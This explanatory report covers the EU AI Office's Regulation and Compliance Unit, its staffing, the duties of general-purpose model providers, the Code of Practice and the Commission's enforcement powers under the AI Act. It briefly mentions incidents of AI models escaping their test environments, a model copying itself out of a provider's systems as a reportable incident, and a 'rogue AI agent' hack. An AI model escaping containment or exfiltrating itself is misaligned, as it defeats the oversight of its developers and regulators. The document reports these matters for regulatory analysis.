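# The European AI Office's Regulation and Compliance Unit and the enforcement of the AI Act

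## What is the Regulation and Compliance Unit, who leads it and is it large enough?

The Regulation and Compliance Unit is one of six units in the AI Office, the European Commission directorate that implements the AI Act. The Commission is the European Union's executive, and the Act is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The unit's code within the Commission is CNECT A2, or Unit A2. It prepares the guidance and secondary rules that add detail to the Act, supports the standards and codes that companies can follow, and coordinates how the Act is applied across the 27 member states. The Commission, rather than the unit, takes the binding decisions in cases and imposes the fines. Public documents usually attribute the unit's work to "the AI Office" or "the Commission", so it is hard to tell how much of it the unit did.

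### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. Most of its provisions cover AI systems, which it sorts by the harm they could do. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It puts strict duties on high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, or as a safety component of a regulated product. Providers of chatbots and image generators must mainly make clear to people that AI is involved. The remaining systems need no regulatory intervention. The law firm CMS gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples.

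The AI Act has a separate chapter on models. A model is a trained network. One or more models, combined with other parts such as a user interface, make up a system that people can use. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can perform many tasks and serve as the base for many products, as the language models behind ChatGPT do. Its provider, the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market, has to document it and meet some other duties. The provider has more duties if the model carries systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

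Whether something is a model or a system largely determines who supervises it. The European AI Office's slides, *EU AI Act*, show the basic split, in which the AI Office supervises GPAI models, national authorities supervise AI systems, and a board of member states coordinates. If a French company uses an American firm's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the AI Office supervises the model and a French authority supervises the tool, which is high-risk because it is used in hiring.

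The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, also makes the AI Office responsible for some AI systems. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, these are certain systems built on GPAI models and systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for AI systems in law enforcement, border management, the judiciary and financial institutions.

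### The AI Office and the work of its units

The Commission announced the structure of the AI Office on 29 May 2024, and the units started work on 16 June. Kroet, in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, described it as a restructuring of an existing part of the Commission. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission turned Directorate A of DG CNECT, its digital department, into the Office. The EU Publications Office's *EU Whoiswho* (2025), the official staff directory, still lists the Office as Directorate A. The Office has no legal personality. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and all references to the Office in the Act mean the Commission.

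The Office began with five units and now has six. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists them as Regulation and Compliance, AI Safety, Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The Office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Judging by their titles, the first two units mainly regulate AI and the other four mostly promote it. The Office's published tasks include both investigating breaches of the Act and increasing the uptake of AI by European companies.

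Unit A2 handles the legal side of the Office's work. When the Commission set up the Office, it gave the unit the job of coordinating the regulatory approach so that the Act applies uniformly across the EU, as EUbusiness' *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* reported. According to IAPP's *Kilian Gross*, a speaker profile of the unit's former head, the unit prepares guidance documents, as well as implementing and delegated acts, which are binding rules that the Commission adopts to fill in the details of a law. It also supports codes of practice, including the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 for GPAI providers, and the work on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A system that meets them is presumed to comply. The Commission's announcement of May 2024 also gave the unit a part in investigations and possible infringements.

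The AI Safety Unit (Unit A3) oversees the evaluation and testing of GPAI models, particularly those with systemic risk, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). A case against a model provider would therefore seem to need A3 to establish what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and A2 to determine whether the facts amount to a breach. The published descriptions do not cover who leads such a case. This has mattered in practice since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect.

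### Who leads the unit and the Office

Unit A2 is older than the AI Office. Kilian Gross, a German lawyer who had worked in the Commission's Legal Service and in the private office of Commissioner Günther Oettinger, took over a unit with the same number, then called Artificial Intelligence Policy Development and Coordination, on 16 January 2020. ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross* records that this unit drafted the Commission's White Paper on AI and then the April 2021 proposal that became the AI Act. Gross and the unit followed the negotiations until the Act was adopted. In June 2024 the unit took its present name and Gross stayed as its head, so the people who had written the first draft of the law became responsible for implementing it. Gross also became deputy director of the Office.

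In November 2025 the Commission named Gross director for enabling and emerging technologies (MLex, *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission*, 2025). That is a different directorate of DG CNECT, covering supercomputers, quantum technology and the European Chips Act. EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross* lists the Unit A2 post among his former ones, but many other web pages, including the IAPP profile and CPDP's conference biography, *Kilian Gross*, still present him as head of the unit.

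Public sources do not confirm who succeeded him. The best place to check is the department's organisation chart. The European Commission's page *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* links to the version dated 1 July 2026.

Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became head of the whole Office. Most of the first unit heads were in place by mid-June 2024. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that the posts of head of AI Safety and lead scientific adviser were still vacant. An internal source expected no announcement before the summer, but both posts took far longer to fill.

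The press first named Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, as head of the AI Safety unit, but he was never appointed. The post stayed empty for about 18 months. Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, was appointed in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Office therefore negotiated the whole Code of Practice, including its safety chapter, without a permanent head of its safety unit.

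The scientific adviser leads the Office's scientific approach to GPAI, with a focus on testing and evaluating models together with the AI Safety Unit. The post was still vacant in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission had planned to fill it internally, but Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few internal officials would have the credentials, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to attract other scientists. The Commission eventually chose an outside candidate, Alessandro Abate, whose appointment the University of Oxford announced in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* in 2026, around the time enforcement began. Abate is a professor of verification and control, a field that develops methods for proving that a system will behave within set limits.

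### The Board, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

Three outside bodies work with the Office. None of them can order a company to do anything.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It coordinates national authorities, shares technical and regulatory expertise and advises on AI policy. Jean Carberry chaired it in November 2026, during Ireland's turn in the rotating presidency of the EU Council. At its meeting on 18 November, the Board endorsed new rules under which it will instead elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The meeting due in early March 2027 will be the first held under these rules.

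The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts who deal mainly with GPAI models. The European Commission (2025) set its size at 60 in the call for candidates, and appointed the members for two-year terms about a year later, shortly before enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists their subjects as systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

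The Panel comes closest of the three bodies to taking part in enforcement. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, which can lead the Commission to use its powers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Panel also supplied some of the questions when the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about incidents in which models had escaped their test environments.

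The Advisory Forum represents large and small companies, academia and civil society. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and the standardisation bodies have permanent roles in it. It advises the Commission and the Board on matters such as standards and implementation problems. In November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs for two years, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent the non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata to represent the commercial ones, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Forum first met in June 2026, too late to shape the Code of Practice or the early guidelines.

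### How many people work there

Members of the European Parliament have pressed the Commission about the Office's size since its first year. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted at least 200 staff for the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In May 2026 Voss and four MEPs from other groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported the letter and a much-repeated figure of 36 people.

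The published figures look contradictory, partly because they count different things. The remaining recent figures come from three other sources. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports an answer to a parliamentary question. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) is an Associated Press article on the start of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang.

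| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned size of the Office, with some 80 still to recruit | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Staff of the whole Office, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
| 2026 | More than 125 | Staff of the whole Office, on its own website | European Commission |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Staff of the whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
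| 2026, before August | Over 40 | Staff of the AI Safety Unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | Staff of the unit that evaluates the most advanced models | The Next Web |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Additional people for the Office | McNeil |
| September 2026 | About 40 | Staff of the AI Safety Unit | Uuk |

For the whole Office, 140 staff is the better figure for mid-2026. The 125 on the Commission's website matches the autumn 2025 count and seems out of date. By either figure, the Office has grown slowly. It took roughly two years to reach the size the Commission originally planned, and it probably missed its target of about 160 for the end of 2025.

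The figures of 36 and 40 are both staff counts for the AI Safety Unit. The difference is too small to matter much, and neither source explains it. It could come from staff turnover or from whether a count includes people on loan. McNeil described the 38 as an expansion of the Office, without saying which units they would join or how many had already started. If all 38 were additional to the 140, the total would approach 180. The AI Safety Unit still had only about 40 people in September, so most of the 38 had either joined other units or not yet started.

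None of these counts is for Unit A2 alone. If AI Safety accounts for 40 of the 140, about 100 people are left for the other five units, the advisers and the management. An even split would give each unit about 20 people, but this is only a rough estimate, and the unit that does the Act's legal work may well be larger than the one for societal good.

### Why hiring has been slow, and whether it matters

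Transformer puts pay first among the Office's hiring problems. Job postings for the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said the salaries were good by the standards of almost any other sector but uncompetitive in AI. EU pay scales are rigid, so the Office cannot simply offer more to the few people it most wants.

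The hiring process makes recruitment harder still. It takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. (The institute also donates to Transformer's publisher.) Staff must be EU citizens. There is also pressure to balance nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was more an unspoken political wish than a rule. The pool of candidates is already small because many European specialists have left for the United States or prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

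The usual comparison is with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It pays above normal civil service rates and accepts applicants of almost any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025. The comparison somewhat favours the institute, which enforces no law and so can put nearly all its effort into research and testing. But it does show that a government can hire technical specialists if it loosens its rules on pay and nationality.

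The Commission's reply is that the Office has grown and has outside help. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the figures of 140 and 40 in her answer. She added that most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency provides support. In a 2025 talk, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, Sioli also presented a tender on AI safety and a network of outside evaluators as ways to build capacity.

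Outside evaluators are useful only if they have access to the models. In the months before August 2026, the Office and its contractors struggled to get access to some of them, including Mythos, according to The Next Web. More staff would not have solved that problem. Virkkunen's response was that companies would be legally required to give access where necessary from August. By autumn 2026 Voss was criticising the Commission's working methods as well as its headcount, arguing that the methods were too slow for the technology.

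There is still a good case that the technical side is understaffed. An open letter of November 2026 noted that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A total of about 40 people would have to check these claims for every provider of a model with systemic risk, while also preparing evaluations and following incidents.

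The evidence that Unit A2 is understaffed is much weaker. The reported shortages concern engineers and scientists, and nobody has published evidence that the unit cannot find lawyers. Its work has grown, however. The Omnibus brought new systems under the Office, enforcement has begun, and guidance and standards for high-risk systems are still to come. Without a headcount, it is impossible to tell whether the unit's staff has kept pace.

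### Should the Office be an independent agency?

Some of the critics' concerns are about the Office's institutional position rather than its size. During the negotiations, Tudorache argued hard for an AI agency or office at European level, and the Parliament's position of June 2023 would have created an independent body with its own legal personality. The final law left the Office inside the Commission.

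The main argument for independence is that the Commission has other interests. It wants European companies to adopt AI quickly, and the same Office runs programmes to encourage this. The Commission also conducts trade policy with the United States, home to most of the companies that the model rules affect, and McNeil noted that recent EU fines on American technology companies had irked President Trump. Satariano and Kang found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to step up regulation. An agency with its own budget and leadership could open a case at an awkward moment more easily than a directorate whose superiors must weigh those other interests.

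But an agency would need new legislation, which could take years and would reopen the Act just as enforcement starts. EU case law also limits how much discretion the legislature can give agencies. The Court of Justice has relaxed that doctrine since establishing it in 1958, but the Commission might well keep the final say on large fines. Keeping the unit in DG CNECT also has advantages. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, through the same department, and ChatGPT now falls under both laws. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has recommended that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments, which is easier within one department.

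An independent agency would probably not find recruitment much easier, because EU agencies generally hire under the same staff rules and pay scales as the Commission. The British institute belongs to a government department, and it hired quickly because ministers exempted it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The political case for an agency is stronger, but it depends on whether the Commission holds back from enforcing the Act in actual cases.

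## What must providers of general-purpose models do, and who wrote the rules?

Several groups wrote the rules for GPAI models. Unit A2's predecessor drafted the 2021 proposal for the AI Act without a chapter on these models, and the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The chapter states the duties in general terms. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on which models and companies the chapter covers, thirteen outside experts finished a Code of Practice on how to comply, and the AI Office published a template for summarising training data. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

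### The two tiers of duty

Article 53 of the AI Act gives every provider of general-purpose AI models four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

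The copyright duty builds on the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. A newspaper, for example, can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The provider's policy must cover how the provider detects and respects such reservations.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The AI Office interprets reportable incidents to include the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying itself out of the provider's systems.

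| Duty | Most GPAI models | Open-source GPAI models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
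| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption applies only if anyone is free to use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the provider publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to obtain separate permission, as Meta's licences for its Llama models did.

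The exemption also disappears once a model carries systemic risk. Meta ranks Muse Wonder with ChatGPT and Claude, and a model at that level has almost certainly passed the systemic-risk threshold, in which case Meta owes the full set of duties whether or not it publishes the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, treated Meta's undecided choice about publication as settling its duties under the Act, which would be true of a smaller model.

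### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Act defines a GPAI model by its generality, which is hard to measure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model therefore probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

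The figure of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). It raised the number after concluding that its smallest reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative. The figure is only an indicator and can be wrong in both directions. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, because it does one thing, but they do cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23.

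Providers can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The other uses the size of the model and its training data. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

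C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is just over 10^25, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The provider would have to notify the Commission, even though the guidelines allow for a 30 per cent error in the estimate. The true total is probably higher, since the formula covers a single training run. Providers must add later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

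Companies that modify someone else's model rarely become its provider. As a rule of thumb, they do if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model above, a third is about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which means training on another 1.4 trillion tokens at the same model size. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion at present. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on the full second tier of duties for the modified model.

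The Act can apply to a model even if its provider never releases it. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope. This matters more now that the leading developers hold back some of their strongest models.

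### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the provider knows that it will. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the deadline can fall before training begins.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not carry systemic risk. It has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission does not accept good safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model that needs them still poses the risk. The systemic-risk duties still apply while the Commission considers the objection. If it accepts the objection, they end on the day the provider learns of the decision.

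The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act go beyond compute. According to a Commission FAQ on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons.

The weak point of this system is its fixed threshold. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so the standard should rise as models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed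 to one, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

A higher compute threshold would spare the AI Office many notifications about models that are no longer exceptional. It would also miss models that reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, unless the Commission designated them individually. Either option would be difficult for the AI Safety Unit, which has about 40 people.

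### How outside experts drafted the Code of Practice

The guidelines set out who has duties, and the Code of Practice describes how to fulfil them. The AI Office gave the drafting of the Code to people outside the Commission. It invited participants in the summer of 2024, selected the chairs and vice-chairs, and opened the process with an online plenary on 30 September. According to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement, 13 independent experts drafted the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders.

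The experts led four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald, who researches AI at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, chaired the group on governance.

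The chairs published drafts of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chairs delivered it on 10 July, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Act also made the AI Office, which had organised the work, and the AI Board responsible for judging whether the Code was adequate, and both decided that it was.

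The Code has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers as separate documents. The Transparency chapter is mostly a form for documenting a model. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories promise to respect machine-readable reservations of rights, to take steps against infringing output, to accept complaints from rightsholders, and not to get around paywalls when collecting web data.

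The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest and concerns only models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept, then tests each model against it and sends the AI Office a report before release. The chapter also covers the provider's internal organisation. Commitment 8 requires it to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. These terms were unclear enough that the Commission's digital department published a legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), more than a year after the Code came out.

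### Did the drafters weaken the Code?

The sharpest dispute was over which risks a provider must assess. The first two drafts of the code included large-scale discrimination among them. The third required assessment of only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider. MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 that a voluntary code must not narrow what legislators had agreed.

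The shorter list has some basis in the Act, which limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, whereas much weaker models can also discriminate. The chairs nevertheless made a concession in the final Code, which keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to look for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Since the provider decides what it has found, discrimination is less securely covered than it was in December 2024.

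CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, objected in March 2025 that external risk assessments would be burdensome. The final text still calls for independent evaluators, but a provider can do without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could be important because few organisations can test the most advanced models.

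Rightsholders lost ground on copyright as the Code was drafted. The first draft would have made signatories check the copyright position of datasets they obtained from others. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain information, and the final version dropped the measure. A signatory therefore promises less about a scraped dataset it buys or downloads than about pages it collects itself. A coalition of authors, performers and publishers declared in March 2025 that having no code would be better than the third draft, and in July it rejected the final Code as well. The Act's own copyright duty still applies to all training data, including datasets obtained from others.

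Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, blamed unequal access in *Coded for privileged access* (2025). Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most civil society groups depended on written comments and large online meetings where participants voted for questions. The AI Office had announced the workshops at the outset, explaining that providers were the Code's main addressees. That is a fair reason to consult them on what is workable, but a weaker one for giving them more time with the drafters on matters such as discrimination, where other groups had at least as much at stake.

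Several changes between drafts match what the companies had asked for, but their access alone does not prove that they brought these changes about, and the published drafts do not show who persuaded whom. The industry also lost some arguments, as the final Code kept outside evaluation and the duty to respect opt-outs. Two of the largest American developers found the Code too strict to sign in full.

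### What signing does and who has signed

Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* emphasises that signing the Code creates no new legal duties. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets its existing duties. The Commission then focuses on whether the provider follows the Code, and may count this in its favour when setting a fine. However, signatories do not get a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards provide that, and the Code is meant to serve in their place until they exist.

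A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in another way that it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Christoph (2026) argued in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that unless the Office visibly acts on this difference, it gives companies no reason to sign.

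The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Euronews reported. Its current list has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. The fall matters little because the companies that dropped off the list were small and obscure, and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, has joined.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 and is still not on the list of signatories. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright rules overreach and signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. A company may sign only some of the chapters, but it loses the Code's benefits for each one it leaves out.

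The signatories also have a say in how the Code works in practice, through a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Some have begun to explain their compliance publicly. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covers OpenAI's account, which appeared just before enforcement began. Such accounts are useful, but each company chooses what to include.

### The training-data summary

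The training-data summary is the only duty under Article 53 whose results anyone can inspect. The AI Office issued its template on 24 July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains they scraped most heavily, normally the top 10 per cent by volume of content. They can describe licensed and other private data in much more general terms. A newspaper can learn whether its website was a major source, but not which articles the provider copied. The summary is therefore at most a starting point for rightsholders who want to sue or negotiate a licence.

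Early compliance was poor. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found in early 2026 that Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open-source models, had published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their data. The article is weak evidence of compliance in late 2026, because it did not count the summaries or name the developers that fell short, and it was written before the Commission could impose fines.

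Some of the missing summaries may not be due yet. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. A version released in 2026 could therefore count as part of a model that was on the market before August 2025, which would give its provider until August 2027 to publish the summary. Digital Watch reported that the Commission was still assessing which newer models had to comply immediately. Outsiders can seldom tell which ones do, because developers rarely disclose which pre-training run a new release comes from.

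## What can the Commission do to a model provider, and what has it done so far?

The Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, evaluate the model, order the provider to change or withdraw it, and impose a fine. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the power to demand information. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the full powers apply only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission exclusively responsible for enforcing the model rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a model provider of a breach therefore has to ask the Commission to act.

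### Requests for information and evaluations

Article 91 allows the Commission to ask for the documentation a provider must keep and anything else needed to check compliance, even without suspecting a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Before sending one, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains its testing and safeguards.

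Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The provider must then give access to the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the access the Commission can require when it evaluates a model. This can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can be as broad as the access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't learn which tests they use and prepare later models for those tests.

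The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, including members of the Scientific Panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This check could be hard to pass, since many of the people who can test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

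### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so the capacity to run evaluations limits this power too.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compared this mechanism to settlements in EU competition law. Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product law, including a statement of the grounds for a measure and normally a hearing before it takes effect.

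The July regulation lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on the basis of a provisional finding that the provider broke the Act. The provider might challenge such an order in court, because the Act does not mention interim measures against model providers and empowers the Commission only to lay down procedures.

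### How large a fine can be

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", in the wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. The maximum depends on T, the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% × T and €15 million

For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent is €6 million, so the fixed limit of €15 million applies, which is 7.5 per cent of turnover. With a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the provider's turnover, the larger the share of it that €15 million represents. Christoph put the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

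These are maximums, and the Commission must set a proportionate amount. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The maximum of 7 per cent of turnover is for companies that use banned AI practices, though press reports sometimes cite it, as Reuters did in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission can also fine a provider that has broken none of its duties concerning the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that a provider can be fined for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access for an evaluation. Failing to answer a request or carry out an order can also lead to a fine. The maximum is the same as for a breach of the main duties, so a company gains little by hiding a problem.

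Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

### Two sets of procedural rules

The July regulation also sets time limits and rules on who may see the evidence. In October the Commission published a draft of similar rules. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft as covering the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus put under the Office's supervision, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. An investigation of that model would follow the July regulation, while an investigation of the chatbot would follow the October rules once the Commission adopts them.

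| | July 2026 regulation | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Providers of GPAI models | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly |
| Implements | Articles 92 and 101 | Articles 75c and 75d, which the Digital Omnibus added |
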